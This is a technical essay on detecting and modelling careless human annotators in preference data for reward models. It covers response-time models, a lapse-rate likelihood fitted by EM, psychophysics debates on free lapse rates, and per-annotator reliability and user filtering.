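### Telling careless answers by their timing

Response times cost even less, because the software can record them without asking anything extra. Survey researchers often flag people who answer faster than a fixed cut-off, such as two seconds per item. A cut-off misses slow careless answers and catches quick careful ones. Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues (2021), in *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*, avoid it by treating the observed times as a mixture of two overlapping distributions. Their model works as follows:

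1. On each screen of survey items, a respondent is either attentive or careless throughout. The log odds of being attentive are the person's general attentiveness minus the difficulty of staying attentive on that screen.
2. Attentive answers depend on the trait that the items measure. Careless answers follow one fixed set of probabilities, whatever the person or item.
3. The logarithm of an attentive response time is normally distributed. Its mean is the item's typical log time, minus the person's speed, minus a term that grows as the person's opinion on the item gets stronger.
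4. The logarithm of a careless response time follows a single normal distribution, the same for everyone and every item.
5. An item's typical attentive time can't be shorter than the typical careless time.

The fit estimates all of these quantities together, along with the probability that each person was careless on each screen. The fixed probabilities in step 2 can cover random clicking, straight lines and zigzags because the model assumes only that careless answers are unrelated to the trait.

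Ulitzsch and colleagues applied the model to 2,847 German students who filled in the questionnaire for PISA 2015, an international school assessment. One screen had seven items on environmental awareness and the other had five on enjoyment of science. The model classed 6.3% of responses as careless (8.0% on the longer screen and 3.9% on the shorter). They also tried the usual approach of flagging students who answered too fast, repeated one answer many times in a row or had a very unusual pattern of answers. This flagged 9.9% of students with strict cut-offs and 22.8% with lenient ones. Raising the time cut-off from one second per item to two increased the number of students flagged as too fast from 64 to 401.

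Careless and attentive answers overlapped heavily in response time. Careless answers typically took 2.1 seconds, but by the fitted distribution they ranged from about 0.4 to 12 seconds. Half of all answers took between 1.6 and 3.8 seconds. For the last item on the longer screen, attentive answers typically took no longer than careless ones. Timing alone could not have separated the two there, so the model had to use the answers themselves and the other items on the screen.

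Nobody knows which students were careless, so the 6.3% can't be checked directly. On data simulated from the model itself, the full version recovered the true values well. A simpler version that used only the total time per screen estimated 9.4% careless responses when the true figure was 5%. Ulitzsch and colleagues call for more research on whether the method identifies carelessness in real data.

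For comparisons, the reward gap could take the place of the trait. The mean log time of an attentive judgment would then be

log(reading time) - speed - γ|d|

where γ measures how much faster people choose when the gap is large. But a comparison usually gives one choice and one time per screen, where the survey gave five or seven of each. The result would therefore depend much more on the assumed shapes of the two time distributions. The assumption that careless answers are faster on average is also less safe. An annotator might leave a page open while watching television, or spend a minute pasting both outputs into an AI tool.

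### Fast answers as strong preferences

Ulitzsch and colleagues allow for people answering faster when their opinions are strong, but the effect they found was small, about 4% per standard deviation. Other researchers use response times mainly for this effect, hoping to estimate the size of the reward gap from how quickly people choose.

Most of them start from the drift-diffusion model, a psychological theory of quick decisions. It assumes that a person accumulates noisy evidence, which drifts toward the better output at a rate equal to the reward gap d, and chooses when the evidence reaches one of two barriers. With the barriers at +1/2 and -1/2, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the exact probability of choosing the better output. The average decision time is tanh(d/2)/(2d), or 1/4 when d is 0. The table shows the average time as a percentage of its value at d = 0.

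| Reward gap d | Chooses the better output | Average decision time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 92% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 76% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 48% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 25% |

Choices are almost the same at a gap of 4 as at a gap of 8, but the decision takes nearly twice as long at 4. If each choice counts as +1 or -1, the average choice at a gap of d is tanh(d/2), so the gap equals the average choice divided by twice the average time.

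In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) turn this identity into a training loss. They can't simply divide averages, because most pairs appear only once. Instead, they first fit a rough reward model to the choices and a second model that predicts the average time for each pair. They then fit the final reward model with a loss designed so that small errors in either of the first two models barely affect the result. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they prove that the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when learning from choices alone, but much more slowly when response times are included.

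In one test with 2,000 simulated pairs, Sawarni and colleagues' method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated reward by 29% to 50%, depending on the distance between the barriers. They also report clear gains on Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of preferences between generated images. They simulated all the choices and response times with the diffusion model of decision-making, including those for the images. The experiments therefore show what one could gain if people behaved as the model describes and never lapsed.

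Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide some support from real people in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*. They had 30 people choose between mobile phone contracts in a laboratory while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Adding response times and gaze durations made the model match the participants' preferences better. But a contract is much shorter than two chatbot answers, and few people will click at random while an eye tracker is recording them.

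Two papers apply the same theory to people with different tastes. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't always adapt to a new kind of person from choices alone, and shows that response times remove this limitation. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives a way to estimate the average preference of a mixed group without knowing who gave which label. It also notes that the standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times, although doing so would take little effort.

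### ResponseRank and a test on real annotators

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, assume only that the same person tends to answer faster when a preference is stronger. They group comparisons by annotator and text length and rank each group from fastest to slowest. The reward model then learns to give every chosen output a higher score than the rejected one, with larger gaps for faster choices. For a fast comparison with gap d₁ and a slow one with gap d₂, measured as chosen minus rejected, training maximizes

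exp(d₁)/(exp(d₁) + exp(d₂) + 1) × exp(d₂)/(exp(d₂) + 1)

With one comparison in the group, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The method matched plain Bradley-Terry training on simulated choices and response times while using 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset of 227 people's timed comparisons of chatbot answers. They trained each reward model 30 times and scored it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

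| Training method | RewardBench 2 score |
| --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry, choices only | 52.6% |
| ResponseRank, ordered by response time | 47.2% |
| ResponseRank, random order | 47.7% |
| ResponseRank, ordered by agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |

Ordering by real response times did no better than ordering at random, and both did worse than ignoring time. The method seems sound, since it gained three points when the order was based on agreement among annotators. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect the problem is how MultiPref recorded time. Its annotators also rated the strength of each preference and wrote justifications, and the recorded time included all of that. Within each annotator, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length and only -0.08 with agreement among annotators, which was the researchers' best measure of true preference strength.

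They also suggest that habitually fast annotators may have given poor labels, which the method then treated as strong preferences. This might explain why ranking everyone's answers together did worse than a random order on MultiPref's own test set, though they offer text length as another explanation.

A careless click can do more damage under ResponseRank's loss than under plain Bradley-Terry, because it can also work against a correct label on an unrelated pair. Suppose an annotator quickly and carelessly picks an output that the model scores 4 points lower than its rival. The same group contains a slower, careful choice that the model already gets right by 2 points. Bradley-Terry training would widen this second gap slightly. ResponseRank narrows it, about six times as strongly, because its loss favors a larger gap for the faster choice.

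### Easy or careless?

A mixture model may classify a fast answer as careless, while a diffusion model treats it as evidence of a large difference in value between the options. Each interpretation can be correct for some answers, but it is hard to tell which ones.

How long an attentive person would need on the particular pair makes a great difference. Suppose 10% of judgments are lapses and a careless answer typically takes 10 seconds. Attentive people typically take 60 seconds on a pair of long, subtle answers, and 20 seconds on a pair where one answer is obviously bad. If the log times have standard deviations of 0.8 for careless answers and 0.5 for attentive ones, the probability that an answer was a lapse is:

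| Time taken | Long, subtle pair | Obvious pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | over 99% | 69% |
| 10 seconds | 98% | 15% |
| 20 seconds | 35% | 5% |
| 30 seconds | 7% | 4% |

A single cut-off of 10 seconds would remove lapses from the long pairs and mostly good labels from the obvious ones.

Text length gives a first estimate of the time needed. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 72 seconds to read two answers of 150 words each, so an annotator who chooses after five seconds can't have read both. But a careful annotator can sometimes choose within a few seconds, for example when one answer opens with an insult or is in the wrong language. People also speed up with practice, as the Setswana students did while their agreement was still high. It is therefore safer to compare each annotator's speed with their own recent speed on texts of similar length than to hold everyone to a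 fixed reading speed.

Golden questions test more directly whether fast answers are careless. Fast answers should be at least as accurate as slow ones if they are fast because the pairs are easy, but accuracy should fall toward 50% if they are careless. Suppose answers given in under 10 seconds are right 70% of the time, while slower ones are nearly always right. If annotators choose at random when they lapse, about 60% of the fast answers were lapses, because a random choice is wrong half the time. Lapses probably make up an even larger share of fast answers on hard pairs, because attentive people rarely answer those so quickly.

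Whether an answer is right also affects how likely it is to be a lapse. On an obvious pair with a reward gap of 4, a 10-second answer has an 8% chance of being a lapse if it is right and an 83% chance if it is wrong. Most comparisons have no known answer, but the developer can repeat some of the quickly answered ones with the sides swapped. If an annotator makes the same choice again, the comparison was probably easy, unless the annotator is following a cue such as length.

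Ignoring the ambiguity can make a diffusion estimate too high or too low. Suppose a pair has a gap of 4, and attentive annotators read for 50 seconds and then take 10 seconds on average to decide. The developer subtracts 50 seconds from every recorded time. If one judgment in ten is an instant coin toss, each coin toss gets a decision time of -50 seconds, and the average decision time drops from 10 seconds to 4. The average choice drops by only a tenth, so the estimated gap rises from 4 to 9. If the developer replaces negative times with zero, the average time also drops by a tenth and the estimate stays at 4. But if the coin tosses came from distracted annotators who took 110 seconds each, the estimate falls to 2.4, below the 2.65 from plain Bradley-Terry.

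Sawarni and colleagues show that a small error in the assumed reading time hardly affects their method. But the error is large when an annotator lapses by skipping the reading or doing something else for a minute.

Discarding fast votes is simpler, and in the diffusion model it does no harm beyond the lost data. For a given gap, right and wrong choices take equally long, so the remaining votes on each pair split the same way as before. This no longer holds when annotators have different tastes. Suppose 40% of annotators strongly prefer answer A, by a gap of 4, and the other 60% mildly prefer answer B, by a gap of 1. Together they choose A 55% of the time. The first group decides faster, and a cut-off that removed all of its votes would leave A with 27%. The reward model would then learn to prefer B, even though every annotator had read both answers.

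## Estimating one lapse rate together with the reward

Checks, repeated questions and response times catch some lapses, but others stay in the dataset, mixed in with attentive labels. A developer can allow for them without knowing which they are, by replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with the lapse likelihood

λ/2 + (1 - λ) / (1 + exp(-d))

and fitting λ along with the rewards. The simplest version uses one λ for every annotator and every comparison.

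### Where the formula comes from

Copas (1988), in *Binary Regression Models for Contaminated Data*, arrived at this model by assuming that a small number of yes-or-no responses are misrecorded. If attentive people choose the better output with probability p, and each choice is flipped at random with probability ε, then the better output is recorded as the choice with probability ε + (1 - 2ε)p. This is the lapse likelihood when ε = λ/2, so we can't tell from the labels alone whether people tossed a coin on 10% of comparisons or hit the wrong button on 5%.

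Copas also observed that fitting methods that resist outliers give larger coefficients than ordinary maximum likelihood, and concluded that the estimates need some shrinkage. Part of the increase undoes the compression of reward gaps that lapses cause. But Bradley-Terry predicts that some honest votes will also go to the worse output, and a method that discounts those votes will make the gaps too large.

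Psychophysicists use the same formula with a different curve in the middle, and Wichmann and Hill (2001) argued for estimating its ceiling from the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the formula to reward learning. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and picked the better clip. When fitting the reward, the team assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random. They reasoned that people have "a constant probability of making an error", which doesn't shrink to zero when the difference in reward becomes extreme.

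Christiano and colleagues assumed the 10% lapse rate rather than estimating it. An error in it may have mattered little, because they rescaled the learned reward to a constant standard deviation before training on it. Rescaling cancels any mistake that multiplies all the rewards by the same number, but not mistakes that distort large gaps between rewards more than small ones.

### Why one bad label does less harm

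Suppose the reward model puts one output ahead by a gap of d and the annotator picks the other. The lapse likelihood gives that label a probability of λ/2 + (1 - λ)/(1 + exp(d)), and the loss is minus the log of this. The gradient measures how strongly the label pulls the gap back. With λ = 0.1:

| Fitted gap that the label contradicts | Bradley-Terry loss | Bradley-Terry gradient | Lapse likelihood loss | Lapse likelihood gradient |
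| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 2.38 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 2.95 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 2.99 | 0.001 |

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, the loss under the lapse likelihood never exceeds -ln(0.05), or 3.00, because coin-toss lapses alone give either label a probability of 5%. The gradient peaks at 0.63, when the label contradicts a reward gap of about 1.5. It shrinks for larger gaps, so the model learns less from labels that contradict its more confident predictions.

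That helps only if the model is right. If a half-trained reward model wrongly scores the worse output 6 higher than the better one, ten correct labels together produce a gradient of size 0.4 on the reward gap, less than half of what a single label produces under Bradley-Terry. The loss can therefore keep a model from correcting an early mistake. Starting with small gaps, or with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, makes this less likely.

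The formula also works for DPO. Luo and colleagues give the exact likelihood for a known flip rate, with the DPO margin in place of the reward gap.

### Fitting by expectation-maximization

A developer can minimize this loss directly by gradient descent, treating λ as one more parameter. An older method, expectation-maximization (EM), gets to the same kind of solution and shows more clearly what the model does with each label. It alternates between two steps:

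1. Given the current rewards and λ, compute for each label the probability that it was a lapse. This is λ/2 divided by the total probability of the label.
2. Set λ to the average of these probabilities. Then refit the Bradley-Terry model, giving each label a weight of one minus its lapse probability.

With λ = 0.1 and a fitted gap of 3, a label that contradicts the gap has a total probability of 0.093, so the chance that it was a lapse is 0.05/0.093, or 54%. For a label that agrees, the chance is 0.05/0.907, or 5.5%. It can't be zero, because a lapsing annotator picks at random and so chooses the better output half the time.

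For a full update, suppose annotators compare outputs A, B and C, with 100 votes on each pair. A beats B 84 times, B beats C 84 times and A beats C 93 times. Rewards of 4, 2 and 0 with λ = 0.1 would produce these votes on average, apart from rounding. Plain Bradley-Terry puts A 1.50 above B and B 1.50 above C. Starting from that fit and λ = 0.1, the first step gives:

| Pair | Fitted gap | Votes for and against | Lapse probability, vote for | Lapse probability, vote against | Expected lapses |
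| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1.50 | 84 and 16 | 6.4% | 23.3% | 9.1 |
| B and C | 1.50 | 84 and 16 | 6.4% | 23.3% | 9.1 |
| A and C | 3.00 | 93 and 7 | 5.5% | 53.9% | 8.9 |

The expected lapses add up to 27.1 out of 300, so the new λ is 0.090. In the second step, the 93 votes for A over C count as 87.9 and the 7 against count as 3.2. For each of the other two pairs, the 84 votes for count as 78.7 and the 16 against count as 12.3. Fitting Bradley-Terry to these reduced counts raises the gap between neighbors from 1.50 to 1.79.

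Two more rounds bring the gap to 1.89. EM then slows, as it often does, and needs dozens of rounds to settle at a gap of 2.00 and a λ of 0.108. These estimates are close to the values that generated the votes, but mostly because the votes have no random error. By a rough calculation, 300 real votes would leave a standard error of 0.08 on λ, so any value from zero to about 0.25 would be plausible. The standard error on the gap would be 0.48, or 0.26 if the developer knew λ.

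A Bayesian fit keeps this uncertainty instead of choosing one value. Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991) extended a Bayesian treatment of outliers to binary regression. They used the Gibbs sampler, which simplifies the problem by drawing plausible values for one unknown at a time.

### Only the easy comparisons reveal λ

The small dataset contains very little information about λ because few of its comparisons are easy. When the gap is near zero, the lapse likelihood is approximately

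1/2 + (1 - λ)d/4

and only the product (1 - λ)d appears. A fifth of judgments could be lapses, or nobody could be lapsing and every gap could be about a fifth smaller. Suppose that λ is 0.2 and no true gap exceeds 1. A model with no lapses and all gaps multiplied by 0.776 then predicts every choice probability to within about 0.2 percentage points. With pairs at a gap of 0.5, it would take some 200,000 votes to separate the two explanations by two standard errors.

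Easy pairs, where the reward gap is large, separate the lapse rate λ from the reward. At λ = 0.1, one vote on a pair with a known reward gap of 6 gives about 19 times as much information about λ as one on a pair with a known gap of 1.

Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a help page for a psychophysics software package, shows how badly a joint fit can estimate the lapse rate. It simulates an observer who never lapses, with 600 trials at each of five stimulus strengths. Even at the strongest, the observer is right only 85% of the time. The best joint fit has a ceiling error rate of 6.6%, which would mean lapses on 13% of trials. Curves with a ceiling error rate of zero or 10% fit the data almost as well. Even after 3,000 trials, the estimate is only slightly more precise than the prior assumption. Because λ trades off against the slope and position of the curve, those are uncertain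 too.

Preference learning has an advantage here if the software shuffles the sides. Attentive choices then split evenly at a gap of zero, so the curve's position is known and λ can trade off only against the scale of the rewards. But nobody knows the gaps in advance, which is a worse problem. If each pair had its own free gap, λ couldn't be estimated from any number of votes. An output that wins 93% of the time might be ahead by 2.6 with no lapses, or by 3.8 with λ = 0.1, and both fit perfectly. In the example with A, B and C, λ can be estimated only because the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two. In a reward model, the estimate comes from whatever the model has learned to treat alike across pairs.

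The estimate also depends on the Bradley-Terry curve being accurate far out in its tail, where there are few data to test it. Pisupati and colleagues warn that low sensitivity, or items that aren't easy enough, can cause errors on the easiest items even without lapses. They counted only errors at the ceiling as lapses, and added lapse terms only when a model comparison favored them. Differences in taste can also be mistaken for lapses. If one annotator in twenty firmly prefers the "worse" output on every easy pair, the fit will give λ = 0.1 even though everyone was paying attention.

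### Fixing, bounding or measuring the lapse rate

The comparisons alone may provide little information about λ, so developers usually have to rely on other information or assumptions. The simplest option is to fix λ in advance, as Christiano and colleagues did. The table shows the effect of fixing it at the wrong value when the true λ is 0.1 and there are enough votes to ignore sampling error.

| Assumed λ | Fitted gap, true gap 2 | Fitted gap, true gap 4 |
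| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.68 | 2.65 |
| 0.05 | 1.82 | 3.09 |
| 0.10 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.12 | 2.09 | 4.95 |
| 0.14 | 2.18 | no finite value |

Guessing too low leaves some of the compression in place, but guessing too high is worse for large gaps, because the observed winning percentage can exceed the assumed ceiling, and then no gap is large enough to explain it. Wichmann and Hill found similarly narrow limits in simulations of the psychometric function, where a fixed value gave nearly unbiased results only if it was within about 0.01 of the true error rate (0.02 on the scale of λ). One author's regular fits ranged from 0 to 0.05, even for a single observer, so no fixed value would have worked. Treutwein and Strasburger (1999), in *Fitting the psychometric function*, complain that researchers often set the rate to zero or a small constant without checking it.

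Fixing λ can still be the best choice when the data contain little information about it. Christiano and colleagues mostly asked annotators to compare pairs on which several copies of their reward model disagreed. This probably selects few pairs with a large, obvious gap in reward, which are the pairs needed to estimate λ.

Wichmann and Hill instead let the error rate vary up to their cap of 0.06, or a λ of 0.12. They write that an observer who really exceeds that needs more encouragement or should be replaced. The bound also keeps the fit from producing a falsely high lapse rate when there are no trials near the ceiling. Other researchers have changed the bound to suit their subjects. Rinderknecht, Lambercy and Gassert (2018) raised it to 0.1 in *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* because they designed their test of wrist position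 for elderly and neurologically impaired people. *A model of audio–visual motion integration during active self-movement* (2025) lowered it to 0.02. Annotators at the end of a long shift may well exceed all of these bounds. An estimate at the bound is a reason to suspect either the bound or the data.

A prior can also constrain λ, making some values more plausible than others without ruling out the rest. *The psychophysics of sugar concentration discrimination and contrast evaluation in bumblebees* used a beta(2, 20) distribution, which has a mean of 9% and a long upper tail, to allow for bees that sample the other flower out of curiosity. Palamedes Toolbox recommends different priors for experienced observers, young children and undergraduates who take part for course credit. If the dataset contains only close calls, though, the estimate of λ will reflect the prior plus a little noise.

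Of these options, only planted checks add data. Palamedes Toolbox calls them "free trials." Golden questions can enter the fit as ordinary comparisons with a very large known gap. In the example with A, B and C, 200 golden questions would cut the standard error of λ from 0.08 to about 0.03, and the standard error of the reward gap from 0.48 to about 0.30. This again assumes that annotators pay equal attention to golden questions and ordinary comparisons.

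Sharing one λ across many kinds of comparison also helps, because the easy kinds then inform the fit for the hard ones. Palamedes Toolbox's *Simple single-condition Bayesian fit of psychometric function* gives this as the default when an experiment has several conditions, because lapses by definition don't depend on the stimulus. *Introspective inference counteracts perceptual distortion* (2023) tested this assumption on its own data, using the lapse likelihood with a Gaussian curve. One shared λ did better than a separate value for each of four conditions on two standard criteria for comparing models. Long chatbot answers differ more from each other than the conditions of a laboratory experiment do, so a developer would want to test a shared λ against separate values for, say, short and long pairs.

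### Does freeing the lapse rate remove the bias?

Psychophysicists agree that ignoring lapses distorts the fit. They have disagreed about how far a free lapse rate puts it right.

Wichmann and Hill base their case on 672,000 simulated datasets. They used seven arrangements of six stimulus strengths, varied the number of trials from 120 to 960 and the true lapse rate from 0 to 0.05, and fitted each dataset with the lapse rate either fixed at zero or free to vary up to 0.06. With the rate fixed at zero, they underestimated the slope by up to 30%, most severely when the arrangement included easy stimuli. More trials narrowed the confidence intervals without reducing the bias, so the true value often lay outside the 95% interval. With the rate free, the estimates of both slope and threshold (the stimulus strength at which the curve is halfway up) were essentially unbiased with 480 or more trials.

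Wichmann and Hill admit that their estimate of the lapse rate was poor, since lapses are rare and only those on easy trials can be detected. They accept this because they let the rate vary only to protect the other estimates. The same approach suits a developer who needs the reward but not λ.

Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the exercise and confirmed that ignoring lapses causes bias. But significant bias remained in both threshold and slope when the lapse rate was free to vary as Wichmann and Hill suggest. In *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, Prins adds that the bias was most serious when an adaptive method chose the stimuli, and that freeing the rate can make it worse. Adaptive methods concentrate trials near the threshold, so the data contain few easy trials from which to learn the rate.

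Linares and López-Moliner (2016), in *quickpsy*, agree with Prins that freeing the rate sometimes removes the bias, but not in general. Their online example reruns the seven arrangements with 160 trials at each stimulus strength and still finds biased thresholds. The test is limited, with only ten simulated datasets for each combination of arrangement and error rate, and the code sets no explicit upper bound at 0.06. Still, two independent attempts failed to reproduce the original result, so I would not rely on a free λ alone. Neither side of the argument gives a reason to expect better from preference data.

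The practical advice is less disputed than the simulations. Prins and Palamedes Toolbox recommend collecting some trials where performance is near ceiling and estimating one lapse rate from all of an observer's data. Prins also designed an adaptive method that presents a very easy stimulus whenever that would most improve the estimate of the threshold or slope. A developer who picks comparisons by the reward model's uncertainty could also include some pairs in which the better option is obvious.

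In *Psychophysics with children*, Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018) asked 70 children aged six to nine and 19 adults which of two patterns of moving dots was faster. Each of three sessions included 16 catch trials with a very large difference in speed. The youngest children made the most errors on the catch trials and the adults made the fewest, but 52% of all participants made none. Participants who made more of these errors also tended to have higher fitted lapse rates, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.70. However, some correlation was inevitable because the fits included the catch trials.

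Manning and colleagues then simulated an observer with a fixed threshold and a lapse rate, defined in the same way as λ, between 0 and 0.4. Increasing the lapse rate from 0 to 0.25 raised the fitted threshold by 0.18 to 0.26 degrees per second, depending on the procedure. The youngest children's thresholds were about 0.8 degrees per second higher than the adults', so lapses on a quarter of trials would explain only about a quarter of the difference.

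Fitting a whole curve also gave less biased thresholds than the running estimates of the adaptive procedures, even with the lapse rate fixed at zero. Much of the protection against bias therefore came from using all the trials together rather than from the lapse term. The lapse term could give only limited help at the highest lapse rates, because Manning and colleagues capped the error rate at 0.1, which allows λ only up to 0.2.

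A lapse term may matter least when comparing conditions. *Path integration from optic flow and the role of eye movements* (2026) refitted its data with a lapse rate for each participant, and the estimates of precision shifted slightly while the differences between conditions stayed the same. The equivalent for a reward model would be a ranking that stays the same when all the gaps between rewards change size. Comparing groups with different lapse rates is riskier, because a fit without the term will make the preferences of annotators who lapse more look weaker.

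### When the reward model can memorize labels

Psychometric curves have too few parameters to fit a single careless answer, but a large neural reward model often can, especially with one label per pair. The joint likelihood is then highest when the model scores every chosen output far above the rejected one and λ is zero, since that gives every label a probability close to 1.

In EM, the estimate of λ falls toward zero as the reward model memorizes careless labels, even though the annotators were just as careless as before. Early in training, the model has learned general patterns, and a careless label might contradict a reward gap of 3. At λ = 0.1, that label has a 54% chance of being a lapse. If the model later memorizes the label, so that the gap becomes 3 in the label's favor, the chance drops to 5.5%. Collecting several votes per pair makes single labels harder to memorize. But if the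 model is flexible enough to fit each pair's vote split separately, it again has a free gap for every pair, and λ cannot be determined.

Fixing λ prevents the collapse and slows memorization, because it reduces the pull of a label that contradicts a gap of 3 from 0.95 to 0.44. The pull never reaches zero, so memorization continues. Fixing λ also creates a different risk. Luo and colleagues point out that the margins of a DPO model grow as training sharpens it. If a gap of 3 grows to 6, the chance that a contradicting label was a lapse rises from 54% to 96%, with no new evidence about the annotator. In their own method, which gives each label a separate weight, discounting labels makes the margins grow further, and a fixed threshold flags more and more labels. They therefore divide the margins by a measure of their spread before computing the weights.

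Christiano and colleagues used held-out data to limit memorization. They trained several reward models and set aside 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, to validate each one. They adjusted a penalty on large network weights to keep the loss on the held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A much larger ratio would have suggested that the model was memorizing.

The developer can also estimate λ from held-out comparisons, since the model hasn't seen their labels. This estimate will tend to be too high, because the model's own mistakes get counted as lapses. Suppose annotators lapse on 10% of easy pairs, which reverses 5% of the labels, and the model is confidently wrong on 5% of the pairs, independently of the lapses. Label and model then disagree on 9.5% of these pairs, and the estimate of λ is 0.19. Estimates from training data tend to be too low, so the two estimates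 give a rough range. Golden questions can narrow it if the developer has kept them out of training.

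## Letting the lapse rate differ between annotators and over time

A single λ applies to the most careful annotator and the most careless one alike. The next step is to give each annotator j a separate attentiveness ηⱼ, so that the probability of choosing the better output becomes

(1 - ηⱼ)/2 + ηⱼ / (1 + exp(-d))

How much it helps to know each annotator's lapse rate depends on the pairs being compared. In the earlier example, 80% of annotators lapse on 5% of comparisons, 10% on 30%, and 10% on 80%, for an average of 15%. On a close call, a label carries only 7% more information on average if the developer knows each person's rate instead of just the average. At a gap of 4, it carries about twice as much information as it would if the developer knew only the average, because a vote for the worse output is very informative when it comes from a careful annotator and almost uninformative when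 it comes from a careless one.

Separate rates also prevent a bias that arises when careless annotators are concentrated on certain topics. If the people who judge code lapse on 25% of comparisons and the people who judge poems lapse on 5%, a model with a shared λ of 0.15 estimates a true reward gap of 2 as 1.6 for code and 2.5 for poems.

### Reliability from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates without an answer key, as long as several people label the same items. Their method is EM with the true labels as the unknowns. It starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and counts how often each person departs from it. It then recomputes the labels, giving more weight to people who make fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

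MACE, a 2013 model for language annotation, comes closer to modeling lapses. It has a hidden variable for whether an annotator was spamming on each item. A spammed label follows that annotator's own habit and doesn't depend on the true answer, so the model can represent one person who picks at random and another who always picks the first option.

Both methods assume that every item has a true label, which doesn't suit close calls. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) replaces true labels with rewards. Its model, Crowd-BT, assumes that true preferences follow Bradley-Terry and gives each annotator a probability of reporting the true preference. Writing that probability as (1 + η)/2 gives the lapse likelihood with a separate η for each annotator, except that Crowd-BT also allows probabilities below one half, where η is negative. If an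 annotator's probability is exactly one half, their labels have no effect on the estimated rewards. If it is below one half, the model counts each label as evidence for the opposite preference, on the assumption that the annotator is malicious or has misunderstood the task.

Chen and colleagues fit the model by alternately updating the scores with the reliabilities held fixed and the reliabilities with the scores held fixed. The starting point matters because the votes are equally probable if every score and every η changes sign, so we can't tell from the labels alone whether a crowd is good or gets everything backwards. They recommend starting by assuming that everyone is perfect. If spammers may be common, they would start from each person's accuracy on a few golden questions. A developer without experts to answer those questions could instead use pairs on which more than ten people voted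 and at least 90% agreed.

One annotator's η is hard to estimate precisely from that person's labels alone. With 50 labels on pairs with a known gap of 2, an η of 0.8 can be estimated with a standard error of 0.15, which rises to 0.28 at a gap of 1. The usual remedy is to assume that everyone's η comes from a common distribution and to estimate that distribution too. If η averages 0.85 across the workforce with a standard deviation of 0.15, an estimate of 0.5 from one annotator's 50 labels at a gap of 1 would be revised to about 0.77.

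### Users who compare a stronger and a weaker model

ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. These users know what they wanted from their own prompts, but nobody pays them to read both answers. The company also can't insert golden questions or repeats into a private conversation, and usually only one person judges each pair, which rules out Dawid and Skene's method. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes generating the two answers with different models, one known to be better than the other. Attentive users should then pick the better model's answer more often than careless users do.

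If attentive users would pick A's answer in a share μ of comparisons, user j picks it with probability

1/2 + ηⱼ(μ - 1/2)

The prompts and answers don't appear in this formula. All that matters is how many comparisons a user made and how often A won. In the simplest version there are two groups of users, careless and attentive, and EM alternates between two steps:

1. For each user, compute the probability of belonging to the careless group, given the current estimates and how often the user picked A.
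2. Set the size of the careless group to the average of these probabilities. Then set each group's η to (2s - 1)/(2μ - 1), where s is the share of picks that went to A in that group. Each user counts toward both groups, in proportion to the probabilities from the first step.

For example, suppose μ is 0.74, a fifth of users are careless (η = 0.2), and the rest are attentive (η = 0.98). Careless users then pick A 55% of the time and attentive users 74%. A user who picks A in 28 of 50 comparisons has a 90% chance of being careless, but one who picks A in 32 has only a 24% chance. If μ were 0.98, attentive users would pick A 97% of the time, and a user who picked A in 32 of 50 comparisons would almost certainly be careless.

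A user's η and μ cannot be estimated separately, however many labels the user gives, because they affect the labels only through a product. A user who picks A 60% of the time may be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or may lapse on 80% of comparisons with μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is the same for everyone and that the company knows it, perhaps from a few tens of comparisons labeled by experts. With fifty expert labels, the standard error on a μ of 0.74 is 0.06, and if the estimate came out at 0.80, a perfectly attentive user would seem to lapse on 20% of comparisons.

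An error in μ matters less for choosing which users to keep. In simulations, Cai and Li found that knowing the true μ hardly helped identify the attentive half of users, though the task became easier as μ rose from 0.6 to 0.9. Knowing μ adds little because, when everyone judges the same number of pairs, ranking users by estimated attentiveness is the same as ranking them by how often they picked A, the stronger model. The filter therefore keeps the users who picked A most often.

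### What the filter did to the trained model

Cai and Li tested the filter on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. With probability η, a simulated user picked the answer that a Skywork reward model scored higher, and otherwise chose between the two answers at random. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the labels with DPO, once with all users and once with the 80% ranked most attentive. In these runs, η averaged 0.75. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the trained model's answer scored higher than the starting model's.

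| Models that wrote the two answers | μ | Win rate, all users | Win rate, filtered | Win rate, filtered by true η |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B, twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

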